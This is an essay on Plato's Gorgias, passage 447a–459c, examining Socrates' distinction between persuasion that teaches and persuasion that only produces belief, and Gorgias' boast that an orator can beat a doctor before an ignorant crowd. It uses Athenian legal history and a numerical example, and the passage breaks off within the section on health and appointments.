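# Teaching and persuasion without knowledge in Plato's Gorgias

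## The conversation between Socrates and Gorgias

The *Gorgias* is a philosophical dialogue that Plato wrote in Athens in the early fourth century BCE. It first discusses rhetoric, the art of public speaking, and its effect on listeners. Socrates questions Gorgias, a famous teacher of rhetoric, and gets him to agree that an orator gives a crowd belief without the knowledge that a teacher gives a pupil. Their exchange raises the questions of what a taught person has that a merely persuaded one lacks, and whether a listener who does not know a subject can tell which speaker does. Both questions now apply to AI systems, which explain their answers to people who often cannot check them. Experimenters have begun to measure whether these explanations help people understand or only convince them.

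Modern estimates of when Plato wrote the *Gorgias* run from shortly after 399 BCE, when an Athenian court condemned Socrates to death, to about 380. Plato wrote it as a play, without a narrator, and, as the *Introduction* to Malcolm Schofield's Cambridge edition notes, he gave few indications of time or place. There are five speakers. Socrates arrives with his friend Chaerephon. Gorgias is staying with Callicles, apparently a young Athenian rising in politics, and has with him a follower, Polus, who has written a book on rhetoric. Other people are also present, and at one point they applaud.

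In the dialogue's three main conversations, Socrates debates Gorgias, then Polus, then Callicles. The last two are long and angry, and they turn to whether doing wrong is worse than suffering it and how a person should live. Both arguments about persuasion are in the conversation with Gorgias, which runs from 447a to 461b, about fourteen of the dialogue's eighty pages.

References such as 453a are Stephanus numbers. Scholars still cite Plato by the pages of the edition that the printer Henri Estienne (Stephanus in Latin) published in 1578. The number gives the page, and the letter, from a to e, gives the part of the page. Most modern editions and translations print these numbers in the margin, so a reader can find the same passage in any of them.

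"Socrates" here means Plato's character. The real Socrates left no writings, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato on Rhetoric and Poetry* (2003) notes that Plato never speaks in his own voice in the dialogues, so a view that Socrates defends may not be Plato's own.

### Gorgias of Leontini

Gorgias was a real person, and he was very famous by the time Plato wrote. He came from Leontini, a Greek city in Sicily. According to the *Brill's New Pauly* entry reproduced in the Perseus Catalog's *Gorgias of Leontini*, the only confirmed date in his life is 427 BCE. That year he led an embassy to Athens to ask for help against the neighbouring city of Syracuse. Scholars place his birth between 485 and 480, based on the embassy and on ancient reports that he lived past a hundred. Wilburn (2024) writes in *Gorgias of Leontini and Plato's Gorgias* that Gorgias's speeches astonished the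 Athenians and that he spent the following decades travelling through mainland Greece as a speaker.

Gorgias also taught for a fee. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gorgias* quotes the later Greek writer Philostratus, who credits him with starting a new kind of performance in which he told the audience to suggest a subject and then spoke on whatever they named. Plato gives him the same habit. When the dialogue opens, he has just invited questions from anyone in the house, and he says that nobody has asked him anything new for many years.

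Xenophon, a soldier and writer of Plato's generation, knew one of Gorgias's paying pupils, Proxenus. As Wilburn reports, Xenophon wrote that Proxenus went to Gorgias to become capable of ruling and out of a desire for great power. Ancient lists of Gorgias's students include many politicians. Some of those names are probably wrong, but the lists suggest that his teaching attracted people with political ambitions.

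The evidence does not settle whether Plato's portrait of Gorgias is fair. In an ancient story, Gorgias reads the dialogue and remarks that he neither said nor heard any of it. Wilburn treats the story as apocryphal and its point as misleading, because the main ideas about the power of speech that Plato gives the character already appear in the real Gorgias's works. Wilburn does not claim that Gorgias believed these ideas. The surviving speeches are playful, and it is difficult to say how much in them is sincere. Plato certainly invented the conversation, but he probably did not invent the position he gives Gorgias in it.

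### Juries and assemblies

Gorgias says that he can persuade law courts, councils, assemblies and any other public meeting. Athenian courts were much larger than the twelve jurors and a judge that "court" suggests to a modern reader. The smallest jury had 201 members, and some important cases went before 1,001, 1,501 or 2,001, according to Bers and Lanni (2003), in *An Introduction to the Athenian Legal System*. Aristotle writes in *Athenian Constitution* that most courts had 500. (These figures are for the fourth century, when Plato was writing; the conversation is set in the fifth.) The jurors were male citizens over thirty, drawn from a yearly panel of 6,000.

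No trial in the Athenian courts lasted longer than a day, and some private cases took less than an hour. A water clock timed the speeches. Water ran through a hole in one pot into another below it, and an attendant plugged the hole while a clerk read out laws or evidence. Aristotle gives the time allowed as volumes of water, such as six gallons for a dispute between rival claimants.

According to Bers and Lanni, a magistrate chosen by lot presided, but he did not instruct the jury on the law or stop a speaker who wandered from the point. The litigants had to find and quote any laws that helped them, and no formal rule prevented them from misrepresenting what they quoted. They could not appeal the verdict. Each litigant normally spoke for himself, though he could buy his speech from a professional writer and pretend to improvise it.

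These jurors were not helpless, however, since many had served often and knew the courts well. Jurors and bystanders also heckled. Bers and Lanni suggest that the noise Plato hated may have done some good, since jurors could use it to tell one another what they knew of the laws or of a witness's credibility. Someone in a crowd of 500 may well know what most of the others do not, and Socrates makes no allowance for this when he talks about crowds.

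The assembly was larger still. Bers and Lanni write that male citizens could vote in it from the age of eighteen, and that they voted on nearly every state decision, from war and peace to a free dinner for someone the city wished to honour. The assembly met on a hillside called the Pnyx, which held about 6,000 people for much of the period, according to Dickinson College Commentaries. A herald read out the proposal and asked who wished to speak. Any citizen could in theory come forward, but Cornell College's *Ariadne* notes that the speakers were usually trained. The Greek word for such a speaker is *rhētōr*, "orator", and *rhētorikē*, the orator's art, comes from it.

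Some of the assembly's business called for technical knowledge. At 455b Socrates mentions meetings to appoint doctors or shipbuilders, and others to discuss walls and harbours. Public doctors existed in Athens. Herodotus, the fifth-century historian, mentions one the city employed in the sixth century, and a decree of 268/7 BCE, translated in Attic Inscriptions Online's *Concerning public doctors*, refers to their tradition of sacrificing twice a year to the gods of healing for themselves and their patients. It is unclear exactly what the post involved in Plato's day, but Gorgias's listeners would have recognised the kind of meeting he later imagines, in which he competes with a doctor for an appointment.

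### The Greek words

The argument depends on a few ordinary Greek words whose English equivalents do not quite match them.

The Greek noun *peithō* means persuasion, and its verb is *peithein*. Greek writers traditionally contrasted persuasion with force, *bia*. In English, saying that a lecturer "persuaded" a class of a theorem sounds slightly off, as if the lecturer had used some trick. Socrates uses the Greek word more broadly, and Gorgias readily agrees that a person who teaches also persuades.

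*Pistis* comes from the same root as *peithō*. It can mean trust, confidence or belief, and in this dialogue it refers to the state of a listener who accepts a claim without knowing it. W. R. M. Lamb translates it as "belief"; other translators prefer "conviction". Either word works as long as the reader does not take it to imply that the belief is false. Socrates also speaks of *doxa*, opinion, and of how things seem to people, and Wilburn classes all of these as belief.

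Socrates contrasts *pistis* with knowledge (*epistēmē*). In this conversation, the person who knows is the person who has learned, and the speaker's corresponding act is to teach (*didaskein*). A speaker who teaches leaves the listener with *epistēmē*, while one who persuades without teaching leaves only *pistis*.

Gorgias favours a different word, *dunamis* (power). Socrates uses it first, when he says he wants to learn what power Gorgias's art has (447c), and he eventually gets an answer about power in the plainest sense.

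### From "speech" to "persuasion"

In Lamb's translation of Plato's *Gorgias* (1925), Socrates arrives too late for a display speech, but would rather ask Gorgias what his art is. He has Chaerephon ask what Gorgias is, in the sense that a man who makes shoes is a shoemaker. Polus insists on answering for his teacher and says that Gorgias practises the finest of the arts. Socrates objects that Polus was asked what the art is, not what it is like, and has praised it as though someone had attacked it (448e).

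Gorgias then takes over. He says that his art is rhetoric, that he is an orator, and that he can make others into orators (449a–b). He agrees to keep his answers short and is rather proud of his ability to be brief. This is a real concession because it rules out long speeches, which are what he does best.

Socrates now asks what rhetoric is about, as weaving is about making clothes and music is about making tunes. Gorgias answers "speech" (449d). Socrates asks whether he means the speech that shows sick people how to get well, and Gorgias says no. He agrees, though, that rhetoric makes people able to speak. When Socrates asks whether it also makes them able to understand what they are speaking about, Gorgias replies, "Of course" (449e). This answer is hard to reconcile with his later agreement that an orator who knows no medicine can be more persuasive than a doctor.

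For the moment Socrates uses the answer to raise a different problem. Medicine also makes people able to understand and speak about the sick, so it too deals in speech, as does every other art within its own field. He asks why nobody calls those arts rhetoric.

Gorgias reasonably replies that other arts consist mostly of work with the hands, whereas rhetoric does everything through speech (450b–c). This distinguishes rhetoric from painting and sculpture, which a person could practise in silence, but not from arithmetic or geometry, which also work almost entirely through speech. Socrates says he does not suppose Gorgias means to call arithmetic rhetoric, but the definition would include it. Each of these arts is distinguished by its subject. Arithmetic deals with odd and even numbers, and astronomy with the movements of the stars, sun and moon, so Socrates asks what subject rhetoric deals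 with (451a–d).

Gorgias says, "The greatest of human affairs, Socrates, and the best," making the same mistake Polus made a few pages earlier. Socrates reminds him of a drinking song that ranks the good things in life as health first, then beauty, then honest wealth. Socrates then imagines the producers of these three goods objecting. The doctor says that his art provides the greatest good, since nothing is better than health. The trainer and the businessman make the same claim for theirs. Gorgias must tell them what he produces that is better (452a–d).

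Gorgias now answers directly that the greatest good is the ability to persuade people with speeches, whether they are jurors in a court, councillors in the council, citizens in the assembly, or people at any other public gathering. He says it brings freedom to people in general and gives the individual who has it rule over others in his own city (452d–e). With this power, he tells Socrates, "you will have the doctor as your slave", and the trainer too. The businessman will find that he has been making money for the man who can speak to the crowd.

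Gorgias claims that whoever can persuade the crowd controls the people who produce health and the other goods, which would make his art the most valuable even if it produced none of them. He does not dispute that health is good or that doctors produce it. Plato probably did not invent the image of slavery. In his *Philebus*, a young man recalls often hearing Gorgias say that persuasion makes all things its willing slaves (58a–b). It is less clear who is willing in the *Gorgias*. The crowd may be, since it has been persuaded, but the doctor has been outvoted without being persuaded of anything.

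Socrates then says that, if he has understood Gorgias, rhetoric is "a producer of persuasion" and that is its whole business. He asks whether rhetoric does anything else to the minds of an audience. Gorgias can name nothing else and calls the definition satisfactory (453a).

Gorgias might have been more careful before agreeing that rhetoric is a producer of persuasion. The wording is Socrates' own, and it leaves out the courts, the assembly, freedom and rule, all of which Gorgias had just mentioned. It also defines rhetoric by its effect on listeners, although Socrates had spent several pages asking for its subject matter. Several arts can have the same effect, just as Socrates had shown that several arts use speech, and he goes on to ask whether rhetoric is the only art that persuades.

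## Socrates' argument that there are two kinds of persuasion

Gorgias has agreed that rhetoric produces persuasion and nothing else. Socrates replies that he still does not clearly understand what this persuasion is or what it is about (453b). He says he has a suspicion, but he would rather ask than guess, so that Gorgias can complete his account in his own way.

Socrates uses the example of Zeuxis, a famous painter of the time, to show that the question is fair. If he had asked what sort of painter Zeuxis was and Gorgias had said "a figure painter", the answer would have been true. But other painters also paint figures, so Socrates could fairly ask which figures Zeuxis painted, and where. The short answer would have been enough if nobody else painted (453c–d). Calling rhetoric a producer of persuasion has the same weakness if anything else produces persuasion too.

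Socrates thinks that anyone who teaches something also persuades, and Gorgias firmly agrees when asked. Arithmetic teaches people about number, so it persuades them. It produces the kind of persuasion that teaches, and that persuasion is about odd and even numbers (453e–454a). Gorgias now has to say what kind of persuasion rhetoric produces and what it is about.

An arithmetic lesson might go as follows, though Socrates does not describe one. A teacher wants a pupil to see that two odd numbers always add up to an even number. She lays out counters for two odd numbers, arranging each set in pairs. Each set has one counter left over, and the two spare counters make another pair. What she said and showed him has led the pupil to accept a claim he did not accept before, and Gorgias is willing to call that persuasion.

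By granting that teachers persuade, Gorgias leaves open the possibility that some orators teach, and Socrates needs a further argument to rule this out. Gorgias would not have helped himself by answering that teachers only show things and leave the persuading to orators. He has already agreed that rhetoric does nothing but persuade, so if teaching is not persuasion, rhetoric never teaches.

Gorgias answers that rhetoric produces the persuasion found in law courts and other public gatherings, and that it deals with what is just and unjust (454b). This subject is surprisingly narrow, since he soon credits orators with the walls and harbours of Athens. Dow (2024), in *What Is True Rhetoric in Plato's Gorgias?*, suggests that justice may be the standard by which a speaker recommends any proposal to a court or an assembly. If so, a speech about a harbour would still fit the definition.

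### The premises

Socrates now turns from what speeches are about to the state in which they leave the listener. His argument at 454c–455a runs as follows:

1. Belief can be true or false.
2. Knowledge cannot be false.
3. So belief and knowledge are different.
4. Those who have learned something and those who merely believe it have both come to accept it through persuasion.
5. So there are two kinds of persuasion, one that gives belief without knowledge and one that gives knowledge.
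6. In courts and other public meetings, rhetoric gives belief without knowledge about what is just and unjust.
7. So the orator does not teach these gatherings about what is just and unjust. He only makes them believe.

Gorgias accepts every step without a struggle.

Since some beliefs are false and no knowledge is, Socrates can validly infer that belief and knowledge are not the same thing. But knowledge might still be a kind of belief, just as equilateral triangles are a kind of triangle even though some triangles have unequal sides and no equilateral triangle does. Socrates' wording allows for this. In Lamb's translation, he speaks of persuasion that provides "belief without knowledge" (454e), and he would hardly need to add "without knowledge" if belief always excluded knowledge.

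True belief is harder for the argument to separate from knowledge. If knowledge were just true belief, both of Socrates' premises would still hold, since some beliefs would be false and no knowledge would be. But an orator who got a jury to believe the truth would then have given it knowledge, and the two kinds of persuasion would differ only in whether the speaker had said something true. Socrates evidently wants a bigger difference, because he takes the orator's listeners to lack knowledge even when what they have heard is true.

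Wilburn collects Socrates' remarks on belief throughout the dialogue and finds that belief tends to change, while knowledge is stable. This would distinguish true belief from knowledge, but Socrates does not mention stability at 454. Plato returns to the distinction in the *Theaetetus*, where a jury correctly believes something that only an eyewitness could know.

Socrates also shifts his terms slightly. He asks whether having learned is the same as having believed, but answers with a fact about knowledge. The answer works only if everyone who has learned something knows it. A pupil whom a bad teacher convinces that seven is even has, in this sense, learned nothing, and the teacher has not taught him. This usage isn't odd, but it means that nobody has taught unless the listener ends up with knowledge.

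### What Gorgias concedes

The conclusion about orators depends on the sixth step, that rhetoric in courts and assemblies gives belief without knowledge. Gorgias grants this step without proof. When Socrates asks which kind of persuasion rhetoric produces, Gorgias says it is obviously the kind that gives belief (454e).

The earlier steps did not commit Gorgias to this answer, because they show that there are two kinds of persuasion but not which kind a particular speech belongs to. He could have said that a good advocate sets out the documents and testimony so clearly that the jurors end up knowing what happened, or that orators sometimes teach.

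The concession is still believable coming from Gorgias. Wilburn finds much the same contrast between belief and knowledge in the real Gorgias's surviving speeches. In the *Encomium of Helen*, which defends Helen of Troy for leaving with her lover, Gorgias says that people cannot easily remember the past, examine the present or foresee the future, so they let unreliable opinion guide them on most matters. In the *Defense of Palamedes*, a man falsely charged with treason tells his judges that their decision would be easy if words could make the truth plain. Since words cannot, he asks them to take their time. Having written that speech, Gorgias would find it awkward to claim that juries leave court with knowledge.

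Gorgias also gives up little, by his own standards, in making this concession. He has been praising rhetoric for the power it gives, and a juror's vote counts the same whether the juror knows or only believes.

Gorgias thinks that justice can be taught. He later says that a pupil who really does not know about justice will learn it from him (460a). In *Gorgias' Defense*, Barney takes his phrasing to suggest that he thinks such a pupil is unlikely. Even so, he claims he can teach privately what he agrees he does not teach to a crowd.

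Socrates needs only Gorgias' agreement to examine him, since he can fairly use Gorgias' own admissions against his account of oratory. But the reader has so far learned little about whether orators can ever teach, because another orator might have answered differently.

### A short time and a large crowd

Socrates gives a reason only after Gorgias has conceded the point. Socrates says the orator merely makes a court or meeting believe, since no orator could "in a short while instruct such a mass of people" in such important matters (455a). He introduces this with "I take it", and Gorgias agrees at once.

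This reason is about the circumstances in which orators speak, and it fits the Athenian courts well, with their timed speeches and large juries. It does not show that speech can never teach, or even that it can never teach a crowd. On Dow's similar reading, Socrates does not rule out in principle that someone could teach a large crowd of citizens all together, but limits of time make it impossible in practice. Socrates' position might also permit a persuasive speech to a large crowd of experts.

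The shortage of time matters more for some subjects than for others. A few minutes are enough for the lesson about odd numbers, but probably not for learning what justice is. But Socrates considers only one occasion, and many Athenian jurors served often. Over the years such a man might hear a great deal of argument about what was just and unjust, and Socrates does not explain why all of it together could not teach him.

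It is less obvious why the size of the crowd should matter. A speaker can go through a proof in front of 500 people as well as in front of five, but she cannot question each of the 500, find out who has misunderstood and go back over the difficult step. Socrates questions one person at a time. Renaud notes in *Dialectic as True Rhetoric in Plato's Gorgias* that Socrates addresses people individually even in the public square. If teaching requires this kind of questioning, a crowd would be an obstacle however long the speaker had. But Socrates does not say here that teaching requires it, and a teacher of arithmetic could presumably lecture.

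Even if orators cannot teach in these conditions, teaching could also still be their business. A doctor on a battlefield may have time only to stop the bleeding, but nobody would conclude that medicine is the art of bandaging. A defender of rhetoric could say that orators can use it to teach but seldom have the chance.

Socrates has a good reply, because Gorgias defined rhetoric as the ability to persuade jurors, councillors and citizens in their meetings (452e). The limits of those meetings are therefore limits on the art as he describes it, whereas medicine is not defined as the treatment of people on battlefields. This fits Dow's account, in which rhetoric is the ability to fill the social role of advising crowds in courts and assemblies. The conclusion that orators do not teach then follows much more naturally, but it applies only to that role in cities like Athens. Socrates would need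 another argument for a city that gave its jurors a month for each case and let them question the speakers.

Wilburn proposes instead that orators fail to teach at least partly because they can speak persuasively on any subject, whether or not they are experts in it. This is a stronger reason than the shortage of time, since a speaker who lacks knowledge cannot pass it on however long he talks. But Socrates does not say that orators lack knowledge until a few pages later, when he compares the orator with the doctor. The reason he gives at 455a, the shortage of time, would apply equally to an orator who knew exactly what justice was.

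### Result, method or aim

Socrates never says directly what makes persuasion belong to one kind or the other. When he introduces the distinction, he describes each kind by the result it produces in the listener (454e). He then calls them *pisteutikē* and *didaskalikē*, adjectives formed from the verbs for believing and teaching. These names are less definite, and translators take them differently. In Lamb's translation, rhetoric produces persuasion "for belief, not for instruction" (455a), which sounds like a purpose. Donald Zeyl, whose translation Renaud quotes, writes of persuasion that "comes from being convinced" and persuasion that "comes from teaching", which sounds like a process.

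Whether persuasion counts as teaching because of its results or its method matters when a teacher fails. Suppose the arithmetic teacher has two pupils. One follows her demonstration with the counters. The other is looking out of the window, but he trusts her and writes the rule down. If results decide, she has taught the first pupil and merely convinced the second, using the same words. If method decides, she has taught both, though the second has not learned. The text favours results, because Socrates says that the teaching kind of persuasion provides knowledge, and the second pupil has none.

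Distinguishing the two kinds of persuasion by their results is awkward for Socrates, however, because a single speech can produce knowledge in one listener and mere belief in another. An advocate might set out a proof that one juror follows, while the juror next to him is persuaded only because he likes the advocate's voice. The claim that rhetoric gives belief without knowledge would then be about what happens to most people in most audiences. It may well be true, but Socrates would have to support it by looking at audiences.

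An orator who happens to speak the truth is harder to classify. Suppose an advocate who doesn't know whether his client is innocent brings the man's weeping children into court, and the jury acquits. The client is in fact innocent, so the jurors now believe something true. Few people would say that the advocate taught them this, and the natural explanation is that the children would have cried just as hard for a guilty father. That explanation concerns the method, or how the jurors came to their belief. So a person who classifies persuasion by its result may still have to look at the method to find out whether the result is knowledge.

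A third way to draw the line, which Irani prefers in *The Purpose of Rhetorical Form in Plato*, is by the speaker's aim. He distinguishes speech meant to convince from speech meant to teach, that is, to get the listener to grasp reasons. On this view the arithmetic teacher was teaching even while one pupil looked out of the window, and people would ordinarily say the same. But a sincere speaker with a false theory of justice may want to be understood, and his listeners may grasp all his reasons and still end up with a false belief. By the test at 454d they have not gained knowledge, so he has not taught them in Socrates' sense.

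### Whether Socrates is condemning rhetoric

At this point Socrates does not say that one kind of persuasion is better than the other, and Gorgias takes no offence. Socrates attacks rhetoric later, when he tells Gorgias and Polus that it is a kind of flattery. He compares it with pastry-baking, which gives the body what is pleasant, whether or not it is healthy (464b–465d).

Some scholars read Socrates' later attack on rhetoric as flattery into the distinction he draws at 453d–455a. Irani, for example, writes that persuasion by conviction aims at flattery and gratification. This may be a fair summary of the whole dialogue, but Socrates has not said it yet, and it does not follow from what he has said. A general may persuade the assembly that it cannot afford a war, and leave the citizens with belief but no knowledge, without flattering anyone.

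Renaud goes further and describes the two kinds as good and bad persuasion. He treats this distinction as basically the same as one Callicles later proposes, between oratory that flatters and oratory that tries to say what is best whether or not the audience enjoys it (503a–b). This seems to me too quick. The pupil in the arithmetic lesson gains knowledge of odd and even numbers, though nobody has tried to improve his character. An honest politician might tell the citizens what is best for them and gain their trust without giving them knowledge. Giving knowledge is therefore separate from aiming at what is good, even if Socrates hopes to find both in the same person.

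Barney better explains how the classification contributes to the later criticism. She argues that Plato means to criticise rhetoric itself, and that Isocrates and Aristotle, who defended rhetoric after him, answered as if he were only complaining about the harm some orators do. If she is right, Socrates needs a description of rhetoric that holds even when the orator behaves well. The distinction between two kinds of persuasion helps to give him one, because an orator who tells a jury the truth with good motives still leaves it with belief and not knowledge.

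Barney also observes that much of Plato's criticism seems to come from Gorgias' own account of the power of speech, with the evaluation reversed. This would explain why Gorgias agrees cheerfully at 454e. He and Socrates can accept the same description of what orators do and disagree about whether orators should be proud of it.

To condemn rhetoric on the basis of this description, Socrates would need another premise, perhaps that people should not decide questions of justice on belief alone, or that a speaker wrongs his listeners by persuading them without teaching them. He states neither here. He comes closest a few lines later, when he says that a city choosing a doctor or a shipbuilder has to choose the most skilful person, and that orators should have no say in the choice (455b). Aristotle later replied that some audiences cannot be taught, so a speaker has to persuade them in some other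 way.

### Speeches that teach

Socrates clearly accepts that some speech gives knowledge, since arithmetic persuades by teaching. It is less clear that he thinks any oratory does. He divides persuasion, not rhetoric, into two kinds, and he and Gorgias agree that orators in courts and assemblies produce only belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy instead reads the *Gorgias* as distinguishing rhetoric that instils belief from rhetoric that instils knowledge.

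After Gorgias agrees that orators only produce conviction, nobody in the dialogue develops the idea of persuasion that aims at teaching, and Irani says that scholars have paid it little attention. He argues that Socrates himself practises it throughout the dialogue, by argument and also by other means. Socrates asks Gorgias and Polus to avoid long speeches, but he makes several himself, including the comparison with pastry-baking, an attack on the great Athenian politicians of the past and the myth about the judgement of the dead that ends the dialogue.

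Socrates excuses the first of these speeches to Polus, who he says did not understand him when he spoke briefly (465e). Irani takes the excuse seriously. He thinks Socrates objects to speeches that aim only to convince, not to length as such, and is willing to use question and answer, analogy, myth or exhortation when it helps someone understand a position and the reasons for it.

Irani's most interesting case is one where persuasion fails. Callicles holds that the good life consists in having large desires and satisfying them. Socrates answers with a story in which an orderly man fills his sound jars and can rest, while an undisciplined man has leaky jars and must keep filling them day and night. Socrates asks whether this has persuaded Callicles that the orderly life is better. Callicles says no, because a man whose jars are full no longer feels any pleasure and lives like a stone. Living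 pleasantly, he says, means having as much as possible flow in (494a–b).

According to Irani, Callicles has nevertheless learned something about himself, because he now sees more clearly what he was committed to when he praised the life of satisfied desire. Socrates also has a definite claim to examine, and he argues against it until Callicles gives up the view that all pleasures are equally good (499b). Irani thinks a rival speech in praise of philosophy would have achieved less, because it would have invited the audience to pick whichever of two attractive pictures it liked.

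This convincingly describes what the story does for the argument. It is less clear that the story teaches in the sense of 454e, where teaching is a kind of persuasion that leaves the listener with knowledge. Socrates may have taught Callicles what his own view implies, but Callicles does not come to know that the orderly life is better, since he does not even believe it.

Another difficulty is that Dow understands teaching as passing on knowledge that the teacher has, while Socrates says in this dialogue that he does not know (509a). Renaud replies to a similar worry that Socrates does know how to conduct an argument, and above all that a person's statements must be consistent with one another and with his actions. That knowledge would let Socrates teach Callicles to notice a contradiction, but it would not be enough to teach him how to live.

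Irani's reading is more plausible for the pastry-baking speech, where Socrates only wants Gorgias and Polus to understand what he thinks of rhetoric and why. The speech fills about a page and a half of Plato's text and takes a few minutes to read aloud, so Socrates could explain himself in a short time. But he was talking to a handful of people, and he knew he had to explain because he had seen that they did not follow his shorter answers. In front of 500 jurors, with a water clock timing his speech, he would have had much less chance to find out whether they followed him.

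## The orator and the doctor before an ignorant crowd

Gorgias has agreed that orators leave a crowd with belief and not knowledge, which raises the question of what a city would want their advice for. Socrates excludes them from the choice of doctors and shipbuilders, and from technical matters in general. Master-builders will advise the city on walls and harbours, and military men on choosing a general or occupying a position (455b–c). He adds that several people in the house probably want to become Gorgias's pupils and are too embarrassed to question him, so he asks on their behalf whether they will be able to advise the city only about right and wrong, or about these other things as well (455c–d).

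Gorgias charges fees, so he can hardly tell prospective pupils that they will have to stay silent when the assembly discusses the harbour. Instead, he promises to reveal the whole power of rhetoric.

### Themistocles and Pericles

Gorgias begins by saying that Athens owes its arsenals, walls and harbours to the advice of Themistocles and in part to that of Pericles, and not to its craftsmen (455d–e). Both men were leading politicians of the fifth century BCE. Socrates replies that he knows about Themistocles only from what people say, but that he heard Pericles himself advising the citizens about the middle wall. Lamb explains in a note that two walls already joined Athens to the coast, one running to the port of Piraeus and the other to Phalerum. The Athenians built the middle wall parallel to the Piraeus wall around 440 BCE, when Socrates was about thirty. It protected a narrow strip of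 land between the city and its port.

Gorgias is right that politicians persuaded the city to undertake these projects. But the citizens had to decide whether to build another wall before anyone had to work out how. Whether the wall was worth its cost depended on the enemy, the fleet and the treasury, and builders have no special knowledge of those. They know how deep to dig the foundations, and Gorgias does not suggest that Pericles argued with them about that. Nor does he show that Pericles was ignorant about whether the city should build the wall. Pericles had commanded Athenian forces and may have understood the city's defences very well.

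So the example shows that orators get their way on public works, but not that a speaker without knowledge can beat an expert on the expert's own subject. Socrates does not make this objection. He says that the power of rhetoric, seen in this light, looks almost supernatural (456a), which encourages Gorgias to claim more. He criticizes the politicians only much later, when he tells Callicles that neither of them knows of a good statesman in Athens, past or present, and that the leaders of the past lacked the genuine art of rhetoric, since otherwise the citizens would not have thrown them out (517a).

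### The contest for the post of doctor

After telling how he persuaded his brother's patients to accept treatment, Gorgias imagines an orator and a doctor arriving in any city and competing in speech, before the assembly or some other meeting, for the post of doctor. He says the city would pass over the doctor and appoint the orator, if the orator wanted the job. He adds that the orator would beat a competitor from any other profession, because he can speak more persuasively than any professional on any subject "before a multitude" (456b–c).

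Gorgias describes the contest to boast about what orators can do, not to recommend appointing them as doctors. He does not say what would happen to the patients. But he compares rhetoric with boxing and says that a man should use his skill fairly, and that an orator has no right to take away doctors' reputations just because he could.

A doctor is a natural opponent for Gorgias to choose. The historical Gorgias had a brother who was a doctor, and he compared speech with medicine in the *Encomium of Helen*. In the passage Wilburn quotes, he says that speech affects the soul as drugs affect the body. Some drugs end an illness and others end a life, and in the same way some speeches cause grief, and others joy, fear or courage.

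Gorgias names no orator who ever won such a contest, and some evidence suggests that Athenians cared whether a doctor had studied medicine. In his *Memorabilia*, Xenophon has Socrates invent a speech for a candidate for public doctor. The candidate tells the citizens that he has never studied medicine, has avoided even seeming to have studied it, and "will endeavour to learn by experimenting on you". Everyone laughs. In another dialogue, Plato has Socrates say that the Athenians listen only to experts on technical questions but let anyone advise them on affairs of state.

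The law courts provide better evidence, because people there had something to lose. Plastow (2019), in *Doctors in Attic Forensic Oratory*, discusses a speech that Demosthenes wrote for Ariston, the victim of a beating. Ariston calls his opponents' witnesses a gang of friends who will lie for one another, and then says his own witnesses include doctors. He tells the jury only their profession, which Demosthenes evidently expected to be enough. Plastow also cites Isocrates, who complained that people submit to a doctor's burning and cutting but reject speeches before knowing whether the speeches could help them. If Isocrates was right, the doctor had an advantage over the orator before either of them spoke.

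This evidence makes Gorgias's boast less likely to be true, but does not refute it. Xenophon's candidate is funny because he admits he has no training. A cleverer man would claim to have some, and Plastow notes that Greek medical writers mention people who pretended to be doctors. Ariston's jurors trusted doctors whom a professional speechwriter had chosen to put before them. A doctor who had to speak for himself against Demosthenes might have done less well.

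### The argument at 458e–459c

Socrates does not ask for evidence. He suspects that Gorgias has contradicted himself and offers to drop the subject if Gorgias would dislike being wrong. Gorgias suggests that the company may be tired, but the company wants more. In the exchange that follows, Plato gives Socrates almost all the words and Gorgias little more than "Certainly" and "Clearly". The argument runs as follows:

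1. On matters of health, an orator convinces a crowd better than a doctor does.
2. A crowd means people who do not know about health. Among people who do know, the orator would not be more convincing than the doctor.
3. The doctor knows about health.
4. The orator is not a doctor, so he does not know what the doctor knows.
5. So, before people who do not know, someone who does not know is more convincing than someone who does.
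6. The same is true of every other art. The orator has no need to know the truth about its subject. He needs only a device of persuasion that makes him appear, to people who do not know, to know better than those who do.

The fifth step follows from the first four. Socrates makes it conditional by adding "supposing the orator to be more convincing than the doctor" (459b). He is telling Gorgias what it would mean if orators persuaded better than doctors, without claiming that they do.

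Gorgias adds the qualification "to the crowd," and he may have been thinking of the size of his audience. Socrates takes the crowd to mean people who lack knowledge. This is an improvement, because Gorgias had just boasted of winning over patients one at a time. He needs listeners who know no medicine, however few they are.

The fourth step is the one Gorgias might have resisted. He had claimed earlier that rhetoric makes people able to understand what they speak about (449e), so he could have said that an orator should study medicine before talking about it. But that would have undermined his boast, because an orator who had to learn medicine first would be competing as another doctor.

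Jenks (2007), in *The Sound of Silence*, describes the result as the ignorant persuading the ignorant. That happens every day, often because nobody better informed is around. The description leaves out the worst part of Gorgias's contest, which is that the crowd prefers the orator even after hearing the doctor.

### A worked example

Invented numbers make it easier to see what the crowd has lost. Suppose 200 people compete over the years for posts as public doctors. Half know medicine, and the other half know none but have trained as speakers. Those who know medicine convince a crowd 60% of the time, and the trained speakers do so 90% of the time.

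The crowd then finds 150 candidates convincing, but only 60 of them (40%) know medicine. The citizens would have done better to draw lots, which would give them a real doctor half the time. Appointing one of the 50 candidates who failed to convince them would have been better still, because 40 of those know medicine.

If the same 200 people speak instead to an audience of doctors, who notice mistakes, those who know medicine might convince the audience 90% of the time and the others 10%. Of the 100 candidates who convince the doctors, 90 would then know medicine. Being convincing is therefore a very good sign of knowledge in front of the doctors, though it was a bad sign in front of the crowd.

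If a share *k* of the candidates know, and those who know convince an audience at rate *a* and the rest at rate *b*, then the share of convincing candidates who know is *ka* / (*ka* + (1 − *k*)*b*). This is lower than *k* whenever *b* is greater than *a*. So Socrates' worry is justified if trained speakers without knowledge succeed more often than doctors do, even if Gorgias does not win every contest.

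The harm this does depends on how many such people apply. If 180 of the 200 candidates knew medicine, 108 of them would convince the crowd, along with 18 of the others, so about 86% of the convincing candidates would know medicine. That is slightly worse than the 90% chance of picking a real doctor by lot, but most patients would still get one. Plastow says a public doctor's pay in fourth-century Athens was fairly modest, so perhaps few orators wanted the job. They had more reason to compete for power over the whole city.

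### Health and appointments

The first step of the argument is about health, but the contest was for a job. To convince people about health, a speaker has to get them to accept medical claims, for example that a patient with a certain fever should not eat, but to win the job he needs their votes. A citizen might think the doctor was right about fevers and still vote for his rival because the rival asked for less money or was less rude.

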